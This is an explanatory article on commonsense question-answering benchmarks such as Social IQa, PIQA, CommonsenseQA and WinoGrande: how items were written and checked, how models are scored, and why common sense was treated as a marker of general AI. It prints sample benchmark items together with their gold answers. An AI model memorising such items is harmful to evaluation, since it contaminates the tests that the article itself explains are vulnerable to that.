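# What commonsense question-answering benchmarks measure, and why they are taken as tests of progress toward general AI

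## What is a commonsense question-answering benchmark?

A commonsense question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of short questions about everyday life, with an answer key, that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The questions are usually multiple-choice, and most adults can answer them easily. The best-known sets date from between 2011 and 2019 and are still in use. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words) on four of them.

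*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) presents Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations. In one question, Tracy accidentally pressed against Austin in a small elevator, and it was awkward. The possible answers to why Tracy did this are (a) to get very close to Austin, (b) to squeeze into the elevator, and (c) to get flirty with Austin.

Researchers call the opening sentence the context. The question and answer options follow it. The option marked correct in the key, (b), is the gold label, and the wrong options, (a) and (c), are distractors. Together, these parts make up one item. Crowdworkers, whom researchers pay through an online platform to write or judge items, produced most of Social IQa and contributed to most of the other benchmarks.

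Readers have to infer the lack of room from what they know about small elevators, because it isn't stated in the context. The question is also oddly worded, since people don't have reasons for accidents. It only makes sense as a question about what Tracy was trying to do at the time. Option (a) is a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't fit with "accidentally" if it is read as Tracy's purpose.

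### What common sense covers

In this literature, common sense is everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that people rarely state because they assume nearly everyone shares it. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in their survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, distinguish it from linguistic knowledge, which covers word meanings and grammar, and from common knowledge, which consists of facts that people do write down, such as that canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals. Common knowledge can vary by region and culture, but Storks and colleagues expect commonsense knowledge to be roughly the same in all humans. An answer key with one correct option per item depends on that expectation.

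Commonsense knowledge includes how objects behave (a trash bag filled with air can serve as a pillow), what people want and feel, which events tend to follow others, and where things are and what they are for. Gevers and Daelemans describe it as a broad body of background knowledge rather than a single, well-defined skill. Each benchmark covers a different part of it. Social IQa tests knowledge of people's intentions and reactions, PIQA the use of physical objects, and HellaSwag how an everyday scene continues. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

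Knowing a fact and drawing an inference from it are separate abilities, so a program could store every fact it needs and still fail to connect them. Storks and colleagues use an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which Jack needs money, shakes his piggy bank, and is disappointed when it makes no sound. The facts are that piggy banks hold coins, that coins are metal, and that metal rattles in a container. The inference is that the silent bank holds no coins, so Jack has no money, which explains his disappointment.

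Some researchers test only whether a model knows the facts. *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) describes a method called probing, in which the tester turns a stored fact into a sentence with a gap and checks how the model fills it. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, filled the gap in "Birds have ___ legs" with "four". Multiple-choice benchmarks mostly test knowledge and inference together, so when a model picks the wrong reason for Tracy's behavior, the score doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact about elevators or failed to apply it.

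### From answers to a score

The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items on which the model's choice matches the gold label. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing: 50% with two options, 33.3% with three, 25% with four and 20% with five. Raw percentages from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly. Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, reported 68.9% for their best version of BERT on ART, a two-option test of choosing the likelier explanation. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, reported 55.9% for BERT on their five-option benchmark. The second score is lower, but it covers about 45% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with about 38% for the first.

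Both of those results came from fine-tuning, which is further training on the benchmark's own training questions. For each option, the program joins the context, question and option into one string, which the model turns into a number. The option with the highest number is the model's answer. Training adjusts the model until the gold option tends to get the highest number. Social IQa has 33,410 training questions. But a fine-tuned model can learn the question writers' habits along with whatever it learns about the world.

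Zero-shot use avoids this, since the model answers without any training on the benchmark or examples from it. Testers also use few-shot prompting, a middle way in which they place a handful of solved items before the question. The older benchmark COPA has no training set. *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, a report by Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele on a competition that used COPA, explains that competitors were meant to find causal knowledge elsewhere.

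*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two common ways to get an answer from a model not fine-tuned for the test. One is to label the options with letters, as on a school exam, and see which letter the model produces. This is the natural way to test a chat model.

The other is log-likelihood scoring. The tester gives the model the question without the options, appends each option in turn, and computes how probable the model finds those words as a continuation. The most probable option counts as the answer. But every extra word multiplies in another probability below one, so long options lose automatically. If each word had a probability of one in ten, a two-word answer would come out at one in a hundred and a five-word answer at one in a hundred thousand, though neither is more surprising word for word. Testers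 therefore usually divide by length:

score(*a*) = ln P(*a* | *q*) / length(*a*)

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the option, and length is the number of characters or tokens, the word fragments that models process. Gu and colleagues divide by the number of characters for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. For CommonsenseQA they use ln [P(*a* | *q*) / P(*a* | *u*)], where *u* is only the word "Answer:". This compares how likely the option is after the question with how likely it is without the question, so an option doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase. They make no adjustment for WinoGrande.

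With log-likelihood scoring, the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them, and an option like "none of the above" makes no sense. Small models not trained to follow instructions often need this method anyway, because they handle the letter format badly. The choice of method can change a score substantially. Gu and colleagues list published results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a science exam. The model scored 60.2% on a public leaderboard that scored continuations and 78.6% in the developer's documentation, which used letters. Both gave the model 25 solved examples first. Gevers and Daelemans chose length-adjusted log-likelihood for their 2026 comparison because it let them treat very different tasks in the same way, though they acknowledge that the method has flaws.

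The last part of a benchmark is the human baseline, the accuracy of people who answer the same items. It runs from 84% on Social IQa's test questions to 99% on COPA, but these baselines were measured in different ways. Talmor and colleagues gave each of 100 CommonsenseQA questions to five workers, with no qualifying test, and took the majority answer, which was right 88.9% of the time. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six points either way. For PIQA, a test of physical know-how, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) also took majority votes, but only from workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task, and accuracy was 94.9%. Majority votes cancel out individual slips, so "human performance" in these papers is often the accuracy of a small group, sometimes one whose members had to pass a qualifying test.

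### How a score can mislead

Arguments about what a score is worth often mention annotation artifacts, which are unintended patterns in how people wrote the options that give away the correct one. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspect that these patterns arise because question writers unconsciously repeat the same tricks. The usual countermeasure is adversarial filtering, in which the builders train a model on part of the data and then remove or replace whatever is easy for it, leaving items that are hard for that model. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) used it to replace individual wrong endings, whereas *WinoGrande* used a variant called AFLite that removes whole items.

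Contamination is the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data, which lets the model recall answers it should work out. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) treats contamination, cues that give away the answer, and badly written questions as separate threats to construct validity, and borrows its checks from people who write exams for students.

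The way researchers use these datasets adds to the contamination problem. Builders often keep the test labels private to prevent cheating, so other researchers can't score models on the test set themselves and instead use a smaller validation set with public labels. *WinoWhat* (2025) studies WinoGrande using WinoGrande's 1,267 validation items for this reason. Anyone can download the answers to those items, so they can end up in training data.

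### The main datasets

The earliest sets were small because specialists wrote every item by hand. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test made of pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the change flips what a pronoun refers to. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz have published 150 such pairs on a web page with the same title. That is enough for an exam but far too few to train a neural network. Most later builders used crowdworkers, and the sets grew from hundreds of items to tens of thousands.

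The sizes below come from the papers and pages already named. Correct answers are in italics, and some samples leave out distractors.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Options | Source of items | Sample item, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2011 | 1,000 | 2 | The researchers themselves | A man lost his balance on a ladder. Result? *He fell off* / he climbed up |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 150 pairs; Sakaguchi and colleagues count 273 single problems | 2 | Experts | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big. What is? *Trophy* / suitcase |
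| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | 12,247 | 5 | Crowdworkers, from a database of concepts | Where would I not want a fox? *Hen house* / England / mountains |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 70,000 | 4 | Video captions and WikiHow articles, with machine-written distractors | A woman chases a dog to give it a bath. Next? *It gets wet and runs off again* |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 43,972, of which 12,282 passed filtering | 2 | Crowdworkers | Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so _ had less time before school. *Robert* / Samuel |
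| ART | 2019 | About 20,000 pairs of observations, over 200,000 explanations | 2 | Short stories, with explanations by crowdworkers | Jenny left a window ajar and came home to a mess. In between? *A thief broke in* |
| Social IQa | 2019 | 37,588 | 3 | Crowdworkers, from a database of everyday events | Alex spilled food all over the floor. What next? *Mop up* / taste the food / run around in the mess |
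| PIQA | 2019 | Over 16,000 for training, about 5,000 held out | 2 | Crowdworkers, from craft instructions | To make an outdoor pillow, blow into a *trash bag* / tin can and tie it off |

### Writing CommonsenseQA and PIQA

Talmor and colleagues started from ConceptNet, a large database that links everyday concepts by labeled relations, such as "a gambler is capable of losing money". They picked groups of three concepts that share the same relation to a fourth. For example, a river is where one finds a waterfall, a bridge and a valley. A crowdworker saw all four concepts and wrote three questions about the river, so that each of the other concepts was the only right answer to one question. One question asks where on a river you could catch water in a cup held upright (the waterfall). Another asks where you could stand to watch the water fall and stay dry (the bridge). Because the options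 are so alike, the worker has to use everyday knowledge in the question to tell them apart. The worker then added two more wrong answers, one from ConceptNet and one of their own.

The difficulty lies almost entirely in those distractors. When Talmor and colleagues replaced them with random concepts, BERT's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. In a sample of 100 questions, 41% involved spatial knowledge, the most common kind, and 15% involved social conventions. The collection is less varied than its size suggests, since 10 of the 122 writers produced more than 85% of the questions. Quality control was fairly light. Two other workers checked each question, and it was kept if at least one of them chose the right answer.

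When building PIQA, Bisk and colleagues first asked workers to name a task and a tool for it, but people kept naming forks, knives, hammers and drills and ignored the hundreds of other things in their homes. So the researchers showed each worker a page from instructables.com, a site where hobbyists post instructions for making things, as inspiration. The worker then wrote a goal, a solution, and a "trick", a similar solution that sounds reasonable but fails. For example, one goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. The solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, so that suction lifts the yolk, while the trick is to keep pushing instead of letting go.

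In roughly 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. Right and wrong solutions also have the same average length, 21.3 words, so length doesn't reveal the answer. Other workers checked the items, and the researchers dropped those with low agreement, often because they required expertise in a field such as woodworking. The researchers then ran AFLite, using BERT to find items with telltale patterns. On the finished test, BERT scored 66.8% and GPT, an older and smaller model, scored 69.2%, although BERT usually beat GPT on other benchmarks. Bisk and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since they had built the dataset to be hard for BERT. The strongest model they tried, RoBERTa, scored 77.1%. Some of its errors on the development questions turned out to be correct answers that a person could confirm only by searching the web.

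## Why was common sense treated as the gap between narrow and general AI?

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as playing checkers, while a general one could do nearly anything a person can. In the 1950s, researchers were already attributing the difference to a lack of common sense. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) noted that programmers were making progress on problems that require high intelligence in people, yet some verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do was still beyond any program. According to the website of McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, the paper may be the first to propose common sense reasoning as the key to AI.

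### A program that takes advice

McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in formal logic and work out what follows from them. A user could improve its behavior just by telling it something, without knowing how it worked inside. This only saves effort if the program draws the obvious conclusions unaided. McCarthy therefore defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it already knows and what people tell it.

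The larger aim was a program that learns from experience as effectively as people do. Existing programs improved only in ways their programmers had anticipated. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust how much weight it gave to each feature of a position, but it couldn't discover an abstract principle of strategy. McCarthy thought a program couldn't learn such a principle unless someone could tell it the principle in words.

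McCarthy's worked example was a trip to the airport. Given facts such as the speaker being at a desk and the desk being at home, the program should conclude that the speaker should walk to the car. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, called the paper half-baked and asked why the speaker shouldn't take a taxi or cancel the flight. His main complaint was that a machine with millions of stored facts would still have to pick out the few that matter, and that McCarthy had left this problem for another paper. McCarthy replied that he meant the example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning, that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this simple level, and that adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved them.

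### Brittle programs and Cyc

By the 1980s, working programs called expert systems applied a specialist's rules to cases in a single field. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, discussed MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. In that area it did about as well as experts in bacterial disease. But if the user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN's rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, and had no way to represent illness or death.

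McCarthy called expert systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognize their own limits. He thought MYCIN, a medical expert system, did reasonably well as long as the doctor using it had common sense.

The Cyc project tried to fix the brittleness of AI systems by writing down the knowledge they lacked. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that decades of work on machine learning and language understanding had failed to scale up because it lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. They planned to build one over the next decade. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Shepherd began in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". They hoped that by the mid-1990s the system would have enough hand-written knowledge to collect more by reading and learning.

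A column in Cognitive World puts the collection at 15 million items and gives a typical one: if you own something, you own all its parts. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) explains that people write each new rule by hand in a logical language, then check that it is general enough, holds by default, and sits in the right context.

Getting a rule to hold by default is harder than it sounds. McCarthy, in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1971 lecture that he wrote up in 1986, used the rule that birds can fly. Penguins and dead birds can't, and neither can a bird with its feet encased in concrete. However many exceptions the author of a rule lists, someone can think of another. Logicians responded with rules of roughly this form:

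bird(*x*) and not abnormal(*x*) → can-fly(*x*)

The program assumes that nothing about *x* is abnormal until some known fact implies otherwise, so nobody has to write every exception into the rule. McCarthy reported that even with this device, a general database of common sense "still seems elusive", because people kept finding situations in which the axioms failed. He considered finding a language for writing such a database to be the key problem of generality in AI.

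*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) credits Cyc with the first large-scale database of commonsense knowledge and notes that the work continues. But outsiders had no way to tell how far the project had got. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a plea for someone to describe and evaluate Cyc systematically. If the project had solved a good part of the problem, other researchers needed to know, and if it had run into trouble, they could learn from its mistakes. A public set of questions with an answer key would at least have allowed a comparison.

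### Language, vision and robots

In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that a lack of common sense affected most areas of AI. They began with questions that sound silly, such as whether sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. A reader needs the answer to work out what "it" refers to when someone pulls the pin out and reports that "it had a hole".

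For language, Davis and Marcus's most telling example came from Google Translate in June 2015. It correctly translated "working" into German as "laboring" in "The electrician is working" and as "functioning correctly" in "The telephone is working". But when they changed the first sentence to "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working", it used "functioning correctly" for the electrician. The program had relied on which words often occur close together. Davis and Marcus called this a statistical proxy for common sense, since it gave the right answer in the simple case without any understanding of what electricians and telephones do. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but the example illustrates a problem for testing, because a tester who had tried only the short sentences would have seen no fault.

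Their example for vision was a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen. People infer that there is a table under the yellow tablecloth and probably a hot-water knob behind the dish rack, though neither is visible. They also gave examples for robots. A robot waiter at a party that finds a dead cockroach at the bottom of a glass shouldn't just pour the wine and serve it, and a cleaning robot that meets a cat should neither run it over nor put it away on a shelf.

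Davis and Marcus credited the field with good theories of categories, time, actions, and the direction in which quantities change. For example, a program can infer that Mozart died before Beethoven from the facts that Mozart was born earlier and died younger. The difficulty was in covering the rest of common sense and connecting these theories to ordinary language.

### DARPA's two strategies

In October 2018 this view reached DARPA, which funds research for the US Defense Department. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) called the absence of common sense "perhaps the most significant barrier" between the narrow applications of the time and more general, human-like AI. Developers still had to train or program a system for every situation. Gunning argued that without common sense a machine couldn't behave reasonably in unforeseen situations, talk naturally with people or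 learn from new experiences.

He judged that Cyc hadn't become a generally useful service, mainly because its black-or-white symbols never quite match human concepts or the way people phrase questions. Programs that gathered facts from the web collected far more than Cyc but did little beyond looking up answers. So he discussed two newer strategies, each with its own exam.

One approach was to build a system that learns from experience, as a child does. Developmental psychologists have worked out roughly when infants come to expect things such as that unsupported objects fall or that people have goals. They do this by showing babies events that violate these expectations and measuring the babies' surprise. Gunning proposed giving machines similar videos and simulations, and comparing their results with milestones for children from birth to 18 months. A machine would have to signal when an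 event violated its expectations, learn the properties of a new object, and solve problems.

The other strategy was to build a system that reads the web, "like a research librarian", and answers questions about everyday life. Benchmarks from the Allen Institute for AI would test it against the general knowledge of an average adult. Gunning's list of benchmarks included abductive inference, physical interaction and social interaction. By the end of 2019 researchers had published a dataset for each: ART, PIQA and Social IQa.

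The institute was already collecting questions from crowdworkers when Gunning wrote, so DARPA didn't invent this kind of test. But his paper proposed using the questions to measure the progress of a possible national research program. They were also much more convenient than the infant exam, which needed a video library, a 3D simulator and probably more psychological research. For the questions, the institute already had automatic scoring, a hidden test set and a public leaderboard.

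Gunning thought that one of the most critical things machines lacked was concepts grounded in perception and movement. He suggested that a person asked whether an elephant fits through a doorway probably runs a quick mental simulation. A written question can test whether a machine gets the right answer, but not whether it used anything like that simulation to get there.

### The argument in steps

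Put together, these sources suggest an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A general AI has to cope with situations its builders didn't foresee.
2. Coping with them takes background knowledge that people rarely state.
3. Questions that people find trivial, but whose answers aren't in the text, sample this knowledge.
4. So rising scores on such questions mark progress toward general AI.

A general AI must, almost by definition, be able to handle unforeseen situations. MYCIN shows that a system without this ability can still be useful if a sensible person supervises it, so the ability matters most for systems that act alone.

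Such systems need more than background knowledge. The waiter robot has to know that guests don't want cockroaches in their wine, but it also has to notice the cockroach and recognize, unprompted, that it matters. This is the problem Bar-Hillel raised. The systems also can't store every useful fact. McCarthy pointed out that nobody remembers a separate sentence for each pair of places one can drive between, so people must work some of this out as they go. In his 1984 lecture, he added that the line between knowledge and reasoning isn't firm, because one programmer can state as a fact what another builds in as a method.

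The idea that trivial questions sample this knowledge is weaker still. A written version of the cockroach case would ask whether to pour wine into a glass with a cockroach in it. Anyone who writes that question has already picked out the fact that matters, and a multiple-choice item also lists the possible responses. So these tests leave out much of the problem that Bar-Hillel considered decisive. There is also no obvious way to draw a fair sample from knowledge that Gunning called potentially unbounded. PIQA's crowdworkers, for instance, kept naming the same few tools. Even when a question's text doesn't contain the answer, the question may be easy for a program that has learned word patterns from a vast amount of other text, as Google Translate had with electricians.

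The last step moves from "general AI needs common sense" to "a high score is evidence of general AI", and this doesn't follow. If every general AI would score well, then a low score counts against a system. A high score counts in its favor only to the extent that systems without general intelligence would fail. In terms of odds:

odds of general AI after a high score = odds before × P(high score | general) / P(high score | not general)

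Passing a commonsense test is strong evidence that a system is general only if narrow systems rarely pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a general AI would pass 95% of the time. If only 5% of narrow systems could pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by 19. If 90% could, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.06. Nobody had shown that narrow systems couldn't do well on commonsense questions, but this was easy to assume in 2018, when machines still did badly on them. Training a system on thousands of similar questions also weakens the evidence, because it makes a pass more likely whether or not the system is general.

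Some supporters of these tests had seen the danger of relying on a single one. The organizers of a 2015 meeting on successors to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, had at first looked for one replacement. One of them wrote in Scientific American that they gave up the idea because there is no one test of intelligence, just as there is no one test of athletic ability. They settled on a competition with several events, including Winograd schemas.

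These objections still allow a weaker conclusion. If common sense is one of several requirements for general AI, better scores can reflect progress on that requirement even without progress on the others. This still assumes that the questions measure common sense, and it leaves open how much more progress general AI would require.

### Common sense as an official criterion

In January 2020, a member of the forecasting site Metaculus made common sense part of a definition of weakly general AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a score of at least 90% on a robust Winograd-type test such as WinoGrande. The other three criteria are a Turing test, a good SAT result and a classic Atari game. Because a system has to meet all four, this definition makes common sense necessary but not sufficient.

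*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A human judge can look for a weak spot and ask more questions about it, which isn't possible with a fixed set of questions.

In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd criterion, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. This count is generous, because GPT-3 did well on the original Winograd schemas but fell well short of 90% on WinoGrande, and the question requires a single system to meet all four criteria. Around the middle of 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median forecast of September 3, 2027, only about six weeks earlier than the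 late-2025 forecast of October 17, 2027.

In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave a more elaborate definition of artificial general intelligence, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. Marcus, who co-wrote the 2015 review, also co-wrote this paper. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points, so 100 points means AGI. Commonsense knowledge is one of five parts of the general knowledge ability and is worth 2 points. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, both get these 2 points, although GPT-4 totals only 27 and GPT-5 totals 57.

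The appendix gives sample questions, such as what is most likely to happen if you drop a glass bottle on a concrete floor. It also requires a model to score above 85% on PIQA and above 80% on the commonsense section of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, without using search tools. There is no partial credit.

The PIQA threshold isn't very demanding. Each item has two options, so a model that could answer 70% of the items and guessed the rest would average 85%, about ten points below the human baseline.

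### From main barrier to two points

Common sense is worth 2 of the 100 points, but a system needs all 100 to qualify, so common sense is still a requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the 2 points as a judgment that it matters little. They weight the ten abilities equally to favor breadth, and accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

They also use the term more narrowly than their predecessors did. McCarthy's definition was about drawing consequences, and Gunning's included an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's minds. *A Definition of AGI* tests most of this under other headings:

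| What earlier writers counted as common sense | Heading in *A Definition of AGI* | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | Commonsense | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Reading comprehension, of which this is 1 point | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Drawing consequences from what one knows | Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding what others believe | Theory of mind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
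| Spotting physically implausible events in a video | Visual perception, of which this is one part | 4 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-4 received full marks for common sense but none for deduction or theory of mind. It would hardly qualify as a program with common sense under McCarthy's definition, which requires a program to deduce consequences from what it knows and is told.

The 2 points could mean that language models solved the original problem. *KNOW* (2024) roughly agrees, arguing that until recently any toddler knew more about the physical and social world than any computer, but that language models now hold much of the unstated knowledge Cyc's staff had tried to write down. It concedes that this knowledge is inconsistent and hard to inspect. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* adds that nobody can give formal guarantees about when a model will use it.

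If this reading is correct, Gunning was partly right. He had complained that developers must train or program a system for every situation, and GPT-4 could handle many tasks without that. But common sense may not be the cause, since training on huge amounts of text could have produced both the everyday knowledge and the wider range of abilities. It also wasn't the last barrier. GPT-4 still fell 73 points short of a full score, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that perhaps the most significant bottleneck today is storing new long-term memories, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 score zero.

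The other reading is that the test was too weak, and GPT-4 got its 2 points for recognizing the better of two written options. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this. They usually treat a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for an ability, and they advise testers to rephrase questions in case a model has trained on them. They repeat the warning for the science and history exams, where the points also depend on checks for memorization and robustness. The commonsense entry sets two accuracy thresholds but doesn't make the points depend on these checks.

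GPT-4's zeros in the table make this second reading hard to dismiss. GPT-5 is better evidence for the first reading, because it earns full marks in every row except the one about video. Its total score is still only 57 points, which suggests that common sense, at least as far as text can test it, was one of several barriers. The cockroach problem remains open on either reading, because every PIQA question specifies what the model should think about.

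## How were the Social IQa questions written and checked?

Crowdworkers wrote Social IQa from events that Sap and colleagues gave them, each with a ready-made question. The events came from ATOMIC, a database that largely the same team had released the year before. Supplying the events kept workers from repeating the same few ideas, as PIQA's workers had, but it also made the whole benchmark depend on one source.

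### The events and the nine kinds of question

In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) describe a knowledge graph, a network in which labeled links connect short phrases. They started with 24,313 events, which are phrases that occur often in stories, blogs and books or appear in a list of idioms. They replaced references to people with placeholders and left a blank for the object where a verb and its object rarely occurred together, as in "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor".

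Crowdworkers then described what usually surrounds each event. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", they wrote that PersonX first needs to put the coffee in the filter and that PersonY will be grateful. Up to three workers answered each kind of question about an event, giving up to four answers each, and the finished graph holds 877,108 of these statements. Other workers reviewed a sample and accepted 86.2% of it. Errors in the remaining statements didn't pass directly into Social IQa, because it reused only the events and the kinds of question from ATOMIC, and workers wrote new answers.

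The graph has nine kinds of link, which its builders call inference dimensions. Six concern PersonX and three concern anyone else involved. *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi, 2019) lists the standard Social IQa question for each dimension. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) counts how often each one occurs in the development set, the public validation items. The examples below come from ATOMIC's entries for paying someone a compliment, except the two marked with an asterisk, which are about making someone's coffee.

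| Dimension | Social IQa question | Example from ATOMIC | Development items |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's motive | Why did X do this? | To be nice | 238 |
| X's needs | What does X need to do before this? | Put the coffee in the filter* | 228 |
| X's character | How would you describe X? | Caring | 287 |
| Effect on X | What will happen to X? | Gets thanked* | 99 |
| X's reaction | How would X feel afterwards? | Good | 223 |
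| X's wants | What will X want to do next? | Chat with Y | 338 |
| Effect on others | What will happen to others? | Y smiles | 119 |
| Others' reaction | How would others feel as a result? | Flattered | 192 |
| Others' wants | What will others want to do next? | Return the compliment | 230 |

Of the questions, 29% are about what people want, 21% about how they react, 15% about what they are like and 12% about their motives. The remaining 23% are split about equally between needs and effects. In the development set, 72% of the questions are about the main character.

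### From an event to an item

The question about Alex's spilled food started as an event description with a blank in it. For 35 cents, a worker added a name and filled in the blank to make the sentence "Alex spilled food all over the floor."

Another worker saw this sentence together with the question "What will Alex want to do next?" The worker first added 7 to 25 words to turn the sentence into a context. In the published item, Alex spilled the food she had just prepared, and it made a huge mess. The worker could also make the question more specific. The worker then wrote two correct answers, "mop up" and "give up and order take out", and two wrong ones. Workers had instructions to make the wrong answers similar to the correct ones in topic, length and style, but subtly incorrect.

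The other distractors came from a method that Sap and colleagues call question-switching. In a separate task, a worker saw the same context with a different question, "What did Alex need to do before this?", and wrote two correct answers, "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". These answers make sense as things that happened before the spill but not as things Alex would want to do afterwards.

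The builders switched questions only within groups that take similar answers: wants, needs and motives; reactions and character; and the two kinds of effect. A question about how someone feels could therefore have a character trait as a distractor, but not an action such as mopping the floor.

This left two correct answers and four wrong ones for each question. The builders picked one correct answer at random and kept the two wrong answers least likely to be true if the correct answer was. If the correct answer is "mop up", "clean the floor" would be a bad distractor because anyone who mops up also cleans the floor. In the published item, the distractors are "taste the food" and "run around in the mess". Both look handwritten because neither would answer the question about what came before. The selection therefore seems to have removed the question-switched answers from this item.

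People wrote all of Social IQa's answer options, and programs only helped to select among them. *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (2020) wrongly describes some of the options as machine-generated.

### Why use correct answers to the wrong question?

Invented wrong answers often contain annotation artifacts such as negations or an unpleasant tone, so a model can learn to avoid the unpleasant option without learning anything about the situation. Bosselut and colleagues reproduce an item in which Alex notices some children singing at a playground. The question is what will happen to Alex, and the options are "hurt the children", "joy" and "tell the children to stop". Most readers would pick "joy" without reading the context. A worker sincerely answering a question has no reason to write something like "hurt the children", so a question-switched answer should sound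 like a correct one.

To test this, Sap and colleagues used a dictionary that rates 20,000 English words on three scales: valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much control it suggests). They compared the average ratings of the different kinds of answer using Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

By convention, values below 0.2 count as small.

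| Comparison with correct answers | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten wrong answers | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Question-switched answers | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The handwritten wrong answers were noticeably less pleasant than the correct ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, always choosing the more pleasant of two answers would pick the correct one about 62% of the time against a handwritten wrong answer, but only about 53% of the time against a question-switched one. Question-switching therefore removed most of the clue from tone.

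Question-switching can also add clues other than tone. In one development item, Kai returns a borrowed computer after ordering a product on it, and the question is what Kai will want to do next. The options are "wanted to save money on shipping", "wait for the package" and "wait for the computer". The first is evidently an answer to why Kai did it, and its past tense shows that it doesn't fit the question. Wording can also reveal a correct answer. For a question about what Remy needs to do before working late, the gold label is "needed to be behind". This is an odd answer, but it is the only option that repeats the verb from the question.

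The switched answers did make it harder to succeed by choosing whatever fits the general topic. Sap and colleagues show an item in which Remy gives a concierge her account details to check into a hotel. Asked what Remy will want to do next, BERT picked "arrive at a hotel", which she has already done. In another, Aubrey loses to Alex at arm wrestling. Asked how Alex feels, BERT chose an answer that fits Aubrey. To get such items right, a model has to keep track of when things happen and who the question is about. Three years later, *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* reported that GPT-3, a much larger model, still mixed up the people involved.

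### How the workers checked the items

Three workers answered each finished item, and the option that most of them chose became the gold label. The builders discarded items with no majority. For the development and test sets, five workers then repeated the check.

Sap and colleagues report an agreement of 0.70 between workers in the first round. This figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

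κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people guessing among three options will agree a third of the time, so a kappa of 0.70 means that two workers chose the same option on roughly 80% of the items. This is good agreement for questions about people's feelings and wishes, but sensible people still differ on a fair number of items.

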